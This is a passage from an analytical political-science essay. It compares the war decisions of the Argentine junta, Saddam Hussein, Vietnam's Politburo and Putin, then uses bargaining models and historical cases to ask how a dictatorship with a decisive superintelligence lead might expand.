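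Weeks accepted that the decision can be rationalized but argued that civilians in the same situation would have been less likely to use force. Weeks thought they would have gone to the United Nations, where many members supported decolonization, and would have paid more attention to British politics instead of judging Britain's resolve from the forces it kept nearby. Argentina's elected governments have pursued the claim through diplomacy since 1983. But they inherited a lost war and a much stronger British garrison, so their restraint is weak evidence of what civilians would have done in 1982.

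A better comparison is with the same military regime in December 1978, when Argentina came close to attacking Chile over three small islands in the Beagle Channel, then pulled back and accepted the pope's mediation. Weisiger raised this as a puzzle for the claim that juntas are generally inclined to use force. The most likely explanation is that Chile had an army on Argentina's border and would certainly have fought, while fewer than a hundred British marines defended the Falklands.

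Galtieri's fellow officers removed him three days after the surrender, as Weeks's theory predicts. The risk of removal had not made him cautious, because he thought he would win. The formula for the value of war multiplies a leader's loss from defeat by his own estimate of the chance of defeat. If he puts that chance at 50 per cent, raising the loss from 10 to 40 lowers the value of war by 15. If he puts it at 10 per cent, the same change lowers the value by only 3. An audience that can punish defeat therefore does little to restrain a leader who doesn't expect to lose, especially if its members share his confidence.

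### Iraq, 1990

American forces captured many of Saddam's records in 2003, including recordings of his meetings. *The Origins of the Iraqi Invasion of Kuwait Reconsidered* (Chardell, 2023) draws on these records, memoirs, and American and British documents. On 27 June 1990 Saddam met his closest advisers to discuss Kuwait, which was lowering the price of Iraq's oil by pumping more than its agreed quota. The government then drew up two plans. Plan A was to seize two Kuwaiti islands and a strip of land up to 50 kilometres deep, and Plan B was to take the whole country. Plan A was the more likely choice until late July.

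The final meeting was late on 1 August, after talks with Kuwait had failed. Just before midnight, Saddam, his foreign minister Tariq Aziz and a handful of other officials decided to remove Kuwait's royal family, and troops crossed the border within hours. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, reports, citing the captured material, that Saddam told his leadership council only four hours before the invasion. The army's chief of staff, Nizar al-Khazraji, later said he learned of the invasion after it had begun. Nobody in this account had the power to stop Saddam.

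The usual explanation for Iraq's 1990 invasion of Kuwait is greed. Iraq owed an estimated $80 billion after its war with Iran, and its oil revenue in 1989 was about half its prewar level. In January 1990 it asked Kuwait to forgive an $8 billion debt and give it another $10 billion, and Kuwait refused. Chardell argues that Saddam was also motivated by a belief that Kuwait had joined an American and Israeli plot to ruin Iraq's economy before an Israeli air strike. Israel had bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. In February 1990 Saddam told other Arab leaders that Soviet decline would leave the United States dominant for about five years, and that Israel would take advantage.

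Some of the evidence for this fear comes from after the invasion, when Saddam and Aziz had reason to present the invasion as self-defence. But Chardell shows that they had said similar things in public and in private for months beforehand, and Israeli military intelligence also concluded that Saddam believed the plot was real. He may also have wanted Kuwait's money. The two motives are hard to separate because he thought the plot worked partly through the oil price.

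If Chardell is right, Saddam could have chosen war without any special appetite for it. For the cautious ruler in the earlier table, war was worth −10. Suppose he comes to believe that staying at peace will itself cost him 30. Compared with peace, victory is now worth 70 instead of 40 and defeat costs only 10 instead of 40, so the value of war is

0.5 × 70 − 0.5 × 10 − 10 = +20

This is close to Debs and Goemans's argument that rulers fight when they expect something terrible to happen if they don't, except that Saddam feared foreign governments more than his own officers. His fear was probably mistaken. Chardell describes an American administration that wanted better relations with Iraq and warned Israel not to attack. It had frozen farm credits to Iraq because its departments disagreed over a banking scandal, but the Iraqis took the freeze as a political decision.

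Saddam's subordinates did little to correct him. Wafiq al-Samarrai, a senior military intelligence officer, doubted the rumours of an Israeli strike and thought they came from the Palestine Liberation Organization, but in May his own directorate sent out a detailed report that a strike was imminent. According to the Washington Institute, Saddam's advisers believed that they survived by never giving him bad news. Chardell finds that they did argue at length about the end of the Cold War, but they mostly took American hostility for granted.

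Chardell rejects the common charge that the American ambassador, April Glaspie, gave Saddam a green light when she told him on 25 July that the United States took no position on his dispute with Kuwait, because American officials had told Iraq the same thing several times that month and Saddam already expected American hostility. According to the Iraqi transcript, Saddam told Glaspie that American society could not accept 10,000 dead in one battle. He seems to have misjudged how much the United States would do. He took all of Kuwait partly because he thought it would give him more leverage to deter the Americans and Israelis. But the invasion brought his army to the Saudi border, and the Saudi king invited in American troops, who eventually numbered about half a million.

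Saddam's survival afterwards fits Weeks's theory. In March 1991 rebels took control of most of Iraq's provinces, and he crushed them with units he had kept loyal. In *The Saddam Tapes*, Woods, Palkki and Stout quote him in 1993 calling the war "beneficial for us". But his survival doesn't show that he had counted on it, and Chardell's evidence is mostly about what Saddam feared would happen if he did nothing. That evidence supports the explanation based on bad information better than the one based on safety from punishment.

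### Vietnam, 1978

Vietnam is a test of the claim that party regimes are cautious. The Politburo made its most important security decisions, and four veterans of the revolution, Le Duan, Truong Chinh, Pham Van Dong and Le Duc Tho, dominated that body. On 25 December 1978 Vietnam launched a full-scale invasion of Cambodia. The Khmer Rouge, a communist movement led by Pol Pot, governed Cambodia at the time, and its rule had killed well over a million Cambodians. Vietnamese troops took the capital in two weeks, set up a friendly government and stayed until 1989.

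The Khmer Rouge had given Vietnam strong reasons to act. They attacked the Vietnamese-held island of Phu Quoc in 1975 and repeatedly raided border villages in the following years. A Vietnamese general interviewed in Hanoi Times' *Vietnam's involvement in fights against Pol Pot a defensive war* says the Khmer Rouge killed 3,157 civilians in the village of Ba Chuc in April 1978. Vietnam first tried smaller steps, sending troops into eastern Cambodia at the end of 1977 and withdrawing them in January. In February 1978 it proposed a ceasefire and a demilitarized strip along the border, but the Khmer Rouge rejected the proposal.

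Historians doubt that the raids alone explain a full invasion and a decade of occupation. *Vietnam's Strategic Thinking during the Third Indochina War* (Path 2020) uses internal party and government documents to identify two further motives, an economic crisis at home and the threat from China, which was arming the Khmer Rouge. The economic motive was a need for foreign help, not a wish to distract the public, and in November 1978 Vietnam signed a treaty of friendship with the Soviet Union. *Why Vietnam Invaded Cambodia* (Morris 1999) puts more weight on the political culture of the two communist movements.

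Vietnam's leaders needed one another's agreement, and they apparently agreed to invade Cambodia. The CIA's *The Vietnamese Leadership and Indochina Crisis of 1979* judged that they seemed to share a general consensus on Cambodia in the months before the invasion, and found no good evidence that anyone had argued for a milder policy. But the CIA was observing from outside, and Path describes heated arguments among factions over policy in general.

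It is also unclear how free Le Duan's colleagues were to object. *Hanoi's Politburo at War, 1969–1975* describes the Politburo in those years as "under the thumb" of Le Duan, an admirer of Stalin. In 1976 the party dropped Hoang Van Hoan, the Politburo member closest to China, and he defected there three years later. The consensus of 1978 may therefore have come partly from removing people who would have disagreed. If Le Duan was nearly a boss, the invasion is weaker evidence against the claim that party regimes are cautious.

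The Politburo prepared carefully. It secured a great-power ally, organized Cambodian exiles into a front that could take over the government, and waited for the dry season. It still misjudged the resistance. According to Path, the leadership did not expect China to invade. He argues that the mistake was not irrational, because Hanoi was not then thinking in terms of the strategy Deng Xiaoping followed, which was to use the crisis to build ties with Western countries and attract their capital and technology. Having several leaders discuss a decision doesn't help much if they all hold the same wrong assumption.

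China soon withdrew, but the occupation of Cambodia went badly for Vietnam. Khmer Rouge survivors regrouped on the Thai border, and Thailand let resistance forces operate from its territory. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations, then a group of five non-communist states, campaigned against the occupation at the United Nations. According to a review of Path's book in the Asian Review of Books, the two-front war drained the economy, endangered the party's rule and helped bring about the market reforms of 1986. Vietnamese troops left in 1989, as Soviet aid was shrinking.

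Le Duan was not punished for the war. He led the party until he died in July 1986, although his colleagues had seven years to remove him. They may have thought the war was worth the losses, since it ended the raids and kept a friendly government in Cambodia. They also shared responsibility for it. When everyone who could punish a leader voted for his war, they can't easily blame him for the result, and this weakens the threat of punishment that is supposed to make party leaders careful.

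The Vietnamese case counts against a strong version of the claim about party regimes, because a party leadership used force to replace a neighbouring government and kept control of that country for a decade. It fits a weaker version, in which party leaders try methods short of war first and choose wars their army can win. Few governments of any type would have ignored raids on that scale, although most would have had more trouble justifying a ten-year stay.

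### Russia, 2022

Putin appears to have planned the full-scale invasion of Ukraine with very few people. RazomUA's *Putin approved a plan for a full-scale war as early as 2020*, a Ukrainian summary of reporting by the Guardian, says that the CIA dates his decision to the first half of 2020. Only a few officials outside the military knew the plans, and the foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, did not. The date is an intelligence assessment that no Russian document has confirmed, and Putin may have settled on a plan before he decided to use it.

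On 21 February 2022, three days before the invasion, Putin had his Security Council endorse, on television, the recognition of two breakaway regions of Ukraine. The head of foreign intelligence, Sergei Naryshkin, stumbled over his answer, and Putin told him to speak plainly. No one at the table opposed Putin. The upper house of parliament had the formal power to refuse to authorize force abroad, but it approved the request unanimously the next day.

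Naryshkin had apparently raised a concern in private. A report by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British think tank, says the head of his agency told Putin it needed more time to prepare and asked him to delay the invasion, but Putin refused, according to Starr FM's *Russian spies more effective than army say experts* (2023), which reprints the BBC's account of the report. So at least one warning reached Putin, but it was about preparation, and asking for more time is much safer than predicting failure.

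The Federal Security Service (FSB), Russia's domestic security agency, had a larger part in the planning. Euromaidan Press's *Russia had a secret plan to wipe Ukraine off the face of the Earth* (2022), a summary of an earlier RUSI report, says that an FSB section became a full directorate in July 2021 to plan the occupation. The agency used extensive surveys of Ukrainians. The Kremlin also concluded that it could invade without significant interference from other countries, because it could bring up forces faster than Ukraine's partners could supply weapons.

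The earlier report, *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia's Invasion of Ukraine* (Zabrodskyi, Watling and colleagues, 2022), draws on captured orders. According to a summary by The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, Russia planned to take over Ukraine in ten days and annex its territory by August. The planners relied on secrecy and deception, so many Russian units were not ready for the fighting they met. Sharing the plan with few people helped hide it from Ukraine but also kept it from officers who might have found its faults.

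Flattery alone probably does not explain the forecast of a short war. The American and British intelligence services, which had no reason to please Putin, correctly predicted the invasion but also wrongly expected Russia to win quickly, according to Taipei Times' *The Phone Call* (2026), a reprint of a Guardian investigation based on more than 100 interviews. Several European services refused to believe the invasion would happen.

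Russia's material advantage helps to explain its planners' confidence. In *Russia's Invasion of Ukraine* (Rhamey, Lanoszka and colleagues, 2025), Thomas Volgy gives Russia an advantage of more than four to one in active troops, nine to one in military spending and seventeen to one in aircraft. He argues that corruption made these figures misleading, and cites estimates that between a fifth and a half of the military budget disappeared. But even if half did, the advantage in spending would still have been about four and a half to one. Corruption therefore can't fully explain the planners' overconfidence, and their belief that Ukrainians would barely resist probably mattered at least as much.

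Putin was still in office in September 2026, with the war in its fifth year. He had outlasted a mutiny in June 2023 by the Wagner mercenary group, whose leader died in a plane crash two months later. In August 2026 the CIA's director went to Moscow to argue that Russia's position was getting worse and that it should make a deal. Putin had planned to meet him but changed his mind after learning the message, according to an unnamed source cited in Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Putin planned to meet with CIA director but decided against it* (2026). If the story is accurate, Putin heard the bad news and avoided discussing it.

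### NATO, ideology or personal rule

Scholars disagree about whether Putin's form of rule caused the invasion. John Mearsheimer, a leading realist, argues that Western governments provoked Russia by expanding NATO towards its borders. Russia demanded in December 2021 that NATO stop expanding. But Seva Gunitsky, a contributor to the forum by Rhamey and colleagues, points out that Mearsheimer's own earlier theory does not depend on such provocation. In that theory, great powers try to dominate weaker neighbours whenever they are strong enough, and Russia had recovered from its 1990s collapse.

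Paul Poast adds in the same forum that former Soviet republics asked to join NATO because they feared Russia, so the danger came before the expansion. Russia's reaction to Finland is also hard to explain if NATO was the main cause of the war in Ukraine. Finland's entry in 2023 more than doubled Russia's land border with the alliance, but Russia did not threaten Finland with anything like that war. A defender of Mearsheimer could answer that Russia's army was busy in Ukraine and that Ukraine matters more to Russian security than Finland does.

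A second explanation is Putin's belief that Ukraine is naturally part of Russia. The Freeman Spogli Institute's *Putin's Imperial Beliefs and Ambitions Explain the Russian Invasion* cites the 5,000-word article on the historical unity of the two peoples that Putin prepared during the pandemic. The belief explains why he wanted Ukraine rather than another neighbour. It also helps explain why he expected little resistance, because he thought Ukrainians who turned to the West had been tricked or bribed.

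Several scholars attribute the invasion to both Putin's beliefs and his unchecked power. Brewminate's *Russian Imperialism*, a republished scholarly chapter, argues that a growing personalist dictatorship let Putin act on his ideas. Sonin (2024) argues in *Modern Imperialism and the Origins of the Russia-Ukraine War* that the invasion required both the Russian imperial tradition and the decay of the Russian state into a corrupt personalist regime. On this view, a party leadership with the same beliefs would have been less likely to invade, and so would an unchecked ruler who didn't care about Ukraine.

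Egorov and Sonin (2023), in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, model how personal rule leads to such decisions. Repression makes a ruler less likely to lose power but puts him in more danger if he does, because his victims and their allies will want revenge. He therefore chooses subordinates for loyalty over competence. They give him worse advice and can't stop him from acting on it, and his bad decisions give him more reason for repression. The model links the ruler's fear of what happens after he falls with the poor information he gets, two reasons that other researchers treat separately. It shows how this process could work but doesn't establish that it led to the invasion of Ukraine.

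In the Naval Postgraduate School's *NPS Professor Takes a Deep Dive into Elected Autocrats*, the political scientist Aleksandar Matovski argues for diversion, saying that Putin invaded Ukraine because his popularity was evaporating ahead of the 2024 election. The evidence for this is thin. Russia's Levada Center, an independent pollster, found that more than 60 per cent of Russians approved of Putin in the winter before the invasion, and he controlled who could run against him.

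None of these explanations easily accounts for why the war began in 2022. Riddle's *Putin's Agency and the Decision for War* asks why Putin would have waited until then if Ukrainian democracy was the threat. The same question applies to personal rule, since Putin had been powerful for many years and had already annexed Crimea in 2014. By 2022, however, his army was better equipped, he had removed the constitutional obstacle to staying in office, and he had spent two years of the pandemic seeing few people. There is therefore a good case that personal rule contributed to the war, but it explains how badly he planned the war better than why he wanted it.

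### The cases against the reasons

The table gives a judgement of how well each reason fits each decision.

| Reason | Argentina 1982 | Iraq 1990 | Vietnam 1978 | Russia 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can punish the ruler for losing | Doesn't fit: officers removed Galtieri | Fits his survival, but not clearly his motive | Doesn't fit well: colleagues shared the decision | Fits his survival, but not clearly his motive |
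| Losing office would mean prison or death | Weak: officers had spared Viola | Partly: he feared a foreign plot to topple him | No sign of it | Possible, but no direct evidence |
| He needs few supporters | Unclear | Partly: Kuwait's wealth could pay them | Unclear | Partly: corruption weakened the army |
| Violent struggles select ambitious men | Weak: Galtieri rose as a career officer | Fits | Partly: the leaders were lifelong revolutionaries | Weak: Putin rose as an official |
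| Officers trust force | Partly, but they backed down over the Beagle Channel | Doesn't fit: the army chief wasn't consulted | Doesn't fit: civilians decided | Doesn't fit: Putin and the FSB led |
| Subordinates hide bad news | Little sign: the officers shared the same hopes | Fits | Little sign, though the leaders misjudged China | Partly: foreign services also expected a quick win |
| War distracts from trouble at home | Weak: the decision came before the big protest | Weak: he wanted money more than a distraction | Weak: the leaders wanted foreign aid | Weak: his approval was still high |

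The most common feature of the four decisions is that the government underestimated how strongly other states would resist. All four made this mistake, but Iraq is the only case with strong evidence that frightened subordinates were a large part of the reason. Argentina's officers and Vietnam's Politburo made similar mistakes in groups whose members could speak more freely.

All four decisions led to war, so the cases can't show how much any reason raises the risk. Suppose small circles of advisers handled 80 crises and went to war in 16 of them, while broader leaderships handled 20 and went to war in four. Small circles would account for four-fifths of the wars, but both kinds of leadership would have gone to war in one crisis out of five. We would also have to study crises that ended peacefully, such as Argentina's with Chile in 1978, to learn whether small circles are more dangerous.

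The choice of cases affects the result. In December 1979 a few members of the Soviet Politburo decided to invade Afghanistan despite warnings from the general staff. If that had been the example of a party regime, party leadership would have looked no better than Putin at using expert advice. The four cases also don't include a strongman.

The evidence is also uneven. Historians can listen to recordings of Saddam's meetings, but accounts of Putin's decision rely mainly on captured orders, intelligence assessments and unnamed officials. If Russia's archives ever open, they may show doubts or debates that nobody outside the Kremlin knows about now, just as the Argentine interviews revealed unknown doubts or debates thirty years after the Falklands War.

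## Estimating expansion when no one can resist

Saddam, Putin, the Argentine junta and the Vietnamese Politburo all expected less resistance than they met. A dictatorship far ahead in superintelligence might correctly expect almost none. No ruler has ever had that advantage, so to estimate what one would do with it, we have to start from a theory of how states bargain, then check it against times when one side was much stronger than the other.

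### Expansion without war

The earlier example of land worth 100 showed that two states can usually find a settlement that both prefer to war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, puts this in general terms by representing whatever they dispute as a line from 0 to 1, and a settlement as the share that one of them gets. Let p be the strong state's chance of winning everything in a war, c its ruler's cost of war, and k the target's cost. War is then worth p − c to the strong state and 1 − p − k to the target. Both prefer any settlement that gives the strong state a share between

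p − c and p + k

In the earlier example p was 0.6 and both costs were 0.1, so this bargaining range ran from 0.5 to 0.7. If p rises to 0.95 and the costs stay the same, the range runs from 0.85 to 1, so the target would rather give up everything than fight.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, calls a state dissatisfied if it expects to get more from a war than it already has. If the target knows how strong the dissatisfied state is, it will concede whatever it takes to prevent a war, because it then keeps what the war would have destroyed. If the dissatisfied state's probability of winning, p, is 0.95 and war costs each side 0.1, the target can concede a share of 0.85 and keep 0.15, while fighting would be worth −0.05 to it.

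An overwhelmingly strong state could therefore expand without fighting, and it would appear in lists of disputes only if it had to threaten openly.

### Two rulers with the same advantage

The theory also suggests when regime type should matter. Suppose that the strong state already has half of what is in dispute. Its ruler gains from making a threat if he expects more than that from a war, so p − c must be greater than 0.5. Suppose also that c, what a ruler loses by fighting, is 0.10 for a constrained ruler, because his colleagues may punish him, and only 0.02 for a personalist ruler. These numbers are invented.

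| Chance of victory | Value of war to the constrained ruler | Value of war to the personalist ruler | Who makes a threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.48 | Neither |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.53 | Only the personalist |
| 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.63 | Both |
| 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.93 | Both |

The two rulers act differently only if the chance of victory is between 0.52 and 0.60. Many cases in the statistical record probably fall in or near that range, because targets could often fight back or find allies. The estimated gap between unchecked rulers and party leaderships may therefore be of little use for predicting what a state that is almost certain to win would do.

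When p is 0.95, the two rulers might still take different amounts. If the target offers just enough to prevent a war, the constrained ruler gets 0.85 and the personalist gets 0.93. But if the strong state sets the terms, it can demand up to p + k, which doesn't depend on its own ruler's costs. If k is at least 0.05, either ruler takes everything.

The example leaves out why the two costs differ. Fearon points out that c measures the cost of war relative to the value of winning, so a low c can mean either that war would cost a ruler little or that he values the prize highly. If a war costs him the equivalent of 2 and the prize is worth 100 to him, c is 0.02. If the prize is worth only 4 to him, c is 0.5, and even certain victory would leave him no better off than the half he already has.

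We can separate fear from desire by raising the real chance of victory from 50 to 95 per cent in the earlier formula, which we used to sort the reasons why unchecked rulers fight more. The last ruler in the table is new, and he is as cautious as the first but values victory at 5 instead of 40.

| Ruler | Value of war at a 50% chance | Value of war at a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious ruler | −10 | +26 |
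| Expects to keep office after a defeat | +5 | +27.5 |
| Wants the prize more | +5 | +54.5 |
| Overrates his army | +6 | +30 at most |
| Cautious and sees little to gain | −27.5 | −7.25 |

The advantage of expecting to survive a defeat falls from 15 to 1.5, because defeat is now so unlikely. Overrating the army also matters less, because a ruler who is nearly certain to win has little room to overestimate his chances. But the gap between the cautious ruler and the one who wants the prize more grows from 15 to 28.5, because winning the prize is now nearly certain. Overwhelming power would therefore remove most of the difference between the regimes if it came from how much their rulers fear punishment, but could widen the difference if it came from how much they want the prize.

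Only the ruler who sees little to gain still avoids war, and his choice depends on the cost of fighting, which the table sets at 10. If superintelligence cut the cost to 1, war would be worth +1.75 to him. A leadership that had never cared much about a neighbour's territory might then take it because doing so was easy. The safest leadership would be one that saw ruling other countries as a burden, since easier victories wouldn't make that burden worth taking on.

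### Why weak states sometimes refuse

Real targets often don't give in to threats, although in Powell's simplest version a target that knows what it faces always does. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) covers 210 cases in which a state explicitly demanded that another change something and threatened force if it refused. The targets complied fully in 41.4 per cent of them. Challengers that spent more on their armed forces than the target succeeded in 36.2 per cent of cases, while those that spent less succeeded in 59.6 per cent. States with nuclear weapons got full compliance from states without them in only 6 of 33 attempts.

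A post on the blog Duck of Minerva objected that these figures would make military weakness an asset in making threats. More likely, the figures leave out strong states' easiest successes. Sechser excluded implied demands, so the data omit cases where a government gave way at a hint. The demands a strong state has to spell out are probably the ones its target most dislikes.

Strong states also ask for more. In Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, a strong state doesn't know whether its target is tough, meaning that war would cost it relatively little. The strong state can make a modest demand that any target would accept or a larger one that a tough target would refuse. Suppose that war would cost a tough target 0.1 and a weak one 0.2. The larger demand is the better choice if the probability that the target is tough is below

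(0.2 − 0.1) / (c + 0.2)

The limit is 33 per cent for the constrained ruler, with c at 0.10, and 45 per cent for the personalist, with c at 0.02, so the personalist gambles more often and meets more refusals. Both limits approach 50 per cent as the rulers' costs approach zero. Greater power would therefore make both rulers bolder and make the party leadership behave more like the personalist.

This holds only while a tough target does better by fighting than by handing over everything. In the example, once the strong state's chance of victory reaches 0.9, even a tough target does better to give in, so the strong state can demand everything without risking war. If this is right, threats are most likely to end in war when a state has a large lead but not an overwhelming one. The strong state might also learn more about its targets. Sechser stresses that a coercer's success depends partly on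 its intelligence about the other side, and AI that could read a government's private messages would show the coercer how much it could demand.

A weak state may also refuse a demand because it expects more to follow. Sechser (2010), in *Goliath's Curse*, argues that weak states resist to gain a reputation for toughness. Suppose the strong state has a 0.6 chance of winning and demands a share of 0.75. A weak target that gives in keeps 0.25 now but reveals its weakness, so the next demand will leave it 0.2. If it fights, it can expect 0.2 now, but the strong state will think it is tough and leave it 0.3 next time. Even if the target values the second round at 80 per cent of the first, fighting is worth 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44 and giving in 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.41. The strong state could prevent the war by demanding less or, as Sechser suggests, by compensating the target.

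In the autumn of 1939 Stalin demanded bases and territory from Finland to protect Leningrad. Finland refused, and the Soviet Union attacked on 30 November. After more than three months of war Finland gave up more land than Stalin had originally demanded, but perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers had died. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania accepted Soviet bases that same autumn, and the Soviet Union annexed all three the next summer. Finland kept its independence, and its refusal seems to have helped, although many other things did too.

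A refusal like Finland's helps a country only if it survives the war and hurts the attacker enough to be left alone afterwards. A small country would gain no reputation by fighting a state that could disarm it within hours while losing almost nothing.

In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro give a different reason for refusing, one that would not disappear. A target gives in only if it believes the demands will then stop, and power makes a state's threats more believable but its promises of restraint less so. They argue that targets refuse because they expect intolerable demands whatever they do, and that a reputation for toughness has little to do with it. In their survey of a representative sample of Americans about an imaginary confrontation with China, respondents were more willing to comply when both China's threats and its assurances were credible.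 They found China's assurances less credible when it was more powerful, and more credible when it had a record of restraint. Because these were ordinary citizens answering a hypothetical question, the result is better evidence of how people reason about promises than of what governments would do.

Libya shows the risk of relying on such a promise. Muammar Gaddafi gave up his nuclear programme in 2003 after seeking assurances that the United States would not press for his removal. In 2011 the United States joined the military intervention that helped overthrow him.

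The problem would be worse if no coalition could resist the dictator. Other states could not punish him for breaking his word, and under a personalist regime nobody at home could either. People who expected him to eventually take everything would lose little by fighting at the start, however poor their odds. They might then force him to choose between fighting a war he would easily win and accepting a smaller gain, and his choice would again depend on what he wanted.

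Two other problems could lead to war before the balance of power had settled. Fearon emphasizes that leaders have reasons to hide or exaggerate their strength. A state might keep its best AI secret so that rivals couldn't copy it, and its targets would then underestimate it and refuse its demands. In Sechser's data, threats accompanied by a show of force succeeded half the time, compared with 12.5 per cent of threats without one. A state with a new and secret advantage would therefore have a reason to demonstrate it, perhaps by using it against a small country.

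The other problem is a rapid change in strength. Powell shows that a state which expects to become much weaker may attack while it still can, since its rival can't bind itself to be generous later. If D is the rise in the rival's chance of winning and d is the share of the prize that war would destroy, a state that cares enough about the future attacks if

D × (1 − d) > d

If war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, a rise of more than 25 percentage points is enough. Superintelligence might well cause a rise that large, so a rival, possibly a democracy, could start the first war to stop the dictatorship before it became unstoppable. But if war would destroy half or more, the rise would have to exceed 100 percentage points, which is impossible. Nuclear weapons might deter the rival for that reason.

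### Colonial conquest

In the late nineteenth century, European armies often fought opponents who could barely hurt them. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, a British-led army lost fewer than 50 men and killed more than 10,000. By 1914 Europeans ruled nearly all of Africa, and the two largest empires there belonged to Britain and France, which had elected parliaments.

Critics of the democratic peace often cite colonial wars. Ravlo, Gleditsch and Dorussen (2003), in *Colonial War and the Democratic Peace*, accept that democracies repeatedly fought such wars, but argue that this doesn't invalidate a theory about how democracies treat each other. They may well be right, but the theory then gives a weak country no reason to feel safe from a far stronger one. British voters could remove a government over a failed war, but this did little to prevent wars that the army expected to win easily.

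Belgium allows an unusual comparison, because its king, Leopold II, was constrained at home and unchecked in Africa. Belgian governments had little interest in colonies, so he acquired the Congo in 1885 as his personal possession. His agents took hostages, killed people and burned villages to make the Congolese collect rubber. The population fell steeply, although historians disagree about how many people died. After an international campaign against his rule, Belgium's parliament took over the colony in 1908. The worst abuses declined, but forced labour continued. Leopold wanted the colony when parliament didn't, and he treated its people worse, but once parliament had control, Belgium kept the colony until 1960.

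*Letting go without a fight*, a study of decolonization in the twentieth century, found that democratic empires were significantly less likely to go to war with their colonies over independence. Portugal's dictatorship, for example, fought in three African colonies from 1961 until its own officers overthrew it in 1974. There were serious exceptions, such as democratic France's war in Algeria. The main reason for the difference appeared to be institutional limits on the executive, which resembles the argument about constrained dictators. Mass politics appeared to matter less.

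Distance, disease, money and sometimes defeat were mostly what limited the conquerors, apart from their own wishes. Ethiopia beat an Italian army at Adwa in 1896 and stayed independent for another forty years. The empires also had rivals, so the parallel with superintelligence is imperfect in two ways. Rivals could restrain each other, as Britain did when it made France withdraw from Fashoda on the Nile in 1898. But governments also seized territory because they feared that someone else would take it first, and a single dominant state would not have that reason to hurry.

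### The American nuclear monopoly

From August 1945 to August 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons. It did not use them to demand that Stalin leave Eastern Europe, and Sechser's list of threats includes no successful American threat against a non-nuclear state in those years. The monopoly also didn't stop Stalin from cutting off the land routes to West Berlin in June 1948. President Harry Truman responded by supplying the city by air. He also sent bombers to Britain. They were of a type associated with the atomic bomb, though these particular aircraft couldn't carry it.

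American restraint in the late 1940s doesn't show how a democracy with overwhelming power would behave, because American power wasn't overwhelming. The United States had about a dozen bombs in 1947 and perhaps fifty in the middle of 1948, and Soviet troops could probably have overrun much of Western Europe while American bombers were attacking Soviet cities. American voters wanted their soldiers home, and the armed forces shrank from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947. Sechser's measure of nuclear advantage records only whether a state has the weapons, so it doesn't capture limits like these.

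American leaders' aims also mattered. They wanted Western Europe and Japan to recover as friendly states, and many governments were asking for American money and protection, so the United States could gain much influence without threatening anyone. American leaders didn't want to govern Poland enough to start another world war. We can't tell how far the United States would have gone with thousands of bombs and no risk to its allies, or what Stalin would have done with a nuclear monopoly.

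American officials also expected the monopoly to last into the early 1950s, longer than it did. A government that believes its advantage is about to end has more reason to use it quickly. Leaders of a state ahead in superintelligence might think they had only months.

### Soviet control of Eastern Europe

The Soviet position in Eastern Europe after 1945 is the closest a dictatorship has come to unopposed power. The Red Army already occupied most of the region, and no Western government would risk a world war to remove it. The case is especially useful for comparing types of dictatorship because the Soviet Union was a boss regime under Stalin and a machine after him.

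Stalin did most of the expanding. He put communist parties in power from Poland to Bulgaria and made their leaders copy his own methods. But when Yugoslavia's leader, Josip Broz Tito, broke with him in 1948, Stalin tried economic pressure and plots but didn't invade. Tito had a battle-tested army and could look to the West for help.

Stalin's successors gave up some of the territory he had held. In 1955 they withdrew from eastern Austria in return for its neutrality and agreed to return a naval base near Helsinki to Finland. But they used force to keep Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. Sechser counts the Soviet threat against Czechoslovakia as one of the six successful threats by a nuclear state, and the invasion that year restored Moscow's control. In this case, a party leadership was less eager than a boss to take territory but willing to use force to keep what he had taken.

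The Soviet Union's decisions also depended on how much resistance it expected. In October 1956 Khrushchev flew to Warsaw to stop the Polish party from choosing Władysław Gomułka as its leader, and Soviet troops moved towards the city. Polish forces prepared to resist, Gomułka promised to stay in the Soviet alliance, and Khrushchev accepted him. Two weeks later Hungary's government announced that it was leaving the alliance, and the Soviet army invaded and overthrew it. In 1981 the Politburo decided against invading Poland and left the Polish army to suppress the opposition.

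In 1989, Mikhail Gorbachev let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall. The Soviet Union still had more than 300,000 troops in East Germany alone and could have tried to stop this by force. It needed Western credit and had spent heavily on its empire, but a different leader with the same debts might have fought. Gorbachev no longer thought keeping control of the region was worth the violence it would take. His choice supports the idea that when nobody nearby can stop leaders, what they want decides the outcome.

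But the Soviet leaders were never completely free to expand. American nuclear weapons kept them from taking Western Europe, and occupying hostile countries was expensive. They also relied on local parties and police, who sometimes bargained with Moscow or refused its orders. A state with superintelligence might need much less local help.

### American wars after 1991

After the Soviet collapse the United States had a larger military lead than any state in modern history. Its military research and development budget equalled 80 per cent of China's total defence spending, according to Monteiro's *Unrest Assured*. The United States was at war for 13 of the 22 years after the Cold War ended, and Monteiro cites this against the many scholars who expected peace because no one would challenge the leading state. A weak government that defied Washington no longer had another superpower to protect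 it, so the United States could attack Serbia in 1999 or Iraq in 2003 without much risk of a wider war.

In the simplest bargaining model, these governments would have given in. Cebul and colleagues think they resisted partly because they had no reason to trust American promises. In the 1990s, Iraq's Tariq Aziz complained that his country had no guarantee against another attack whether or not it obeyed the weapons inspectors. So overwhelming power doesn't always let a state expand without a fight, at least when its promises aren't credible.

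The aims of American wars matter as much as their number. The United States overthrew governments in Afghanistan and Iraq but annexed neither country, and it left Iraq at the end of 2011. A ruler who wanted land or permanent obedience would have used the same advantage differently. Even so, American voters were a weak check on starting wars. NATO lost nobody to enemy fire in 78 days of bombing Serbia, and Congress authorized the invasion of Iraq by large majorities. Voters turned against the Iraq war only once it was long and costly. Sechser's data also suggest that voters are a weak check, since democracies made 36 per cent of the threats between pairs of states but accounted for about 32 per cent of country-years. The comparison doesn't adjust for power, and several of the strongest states were democracies.

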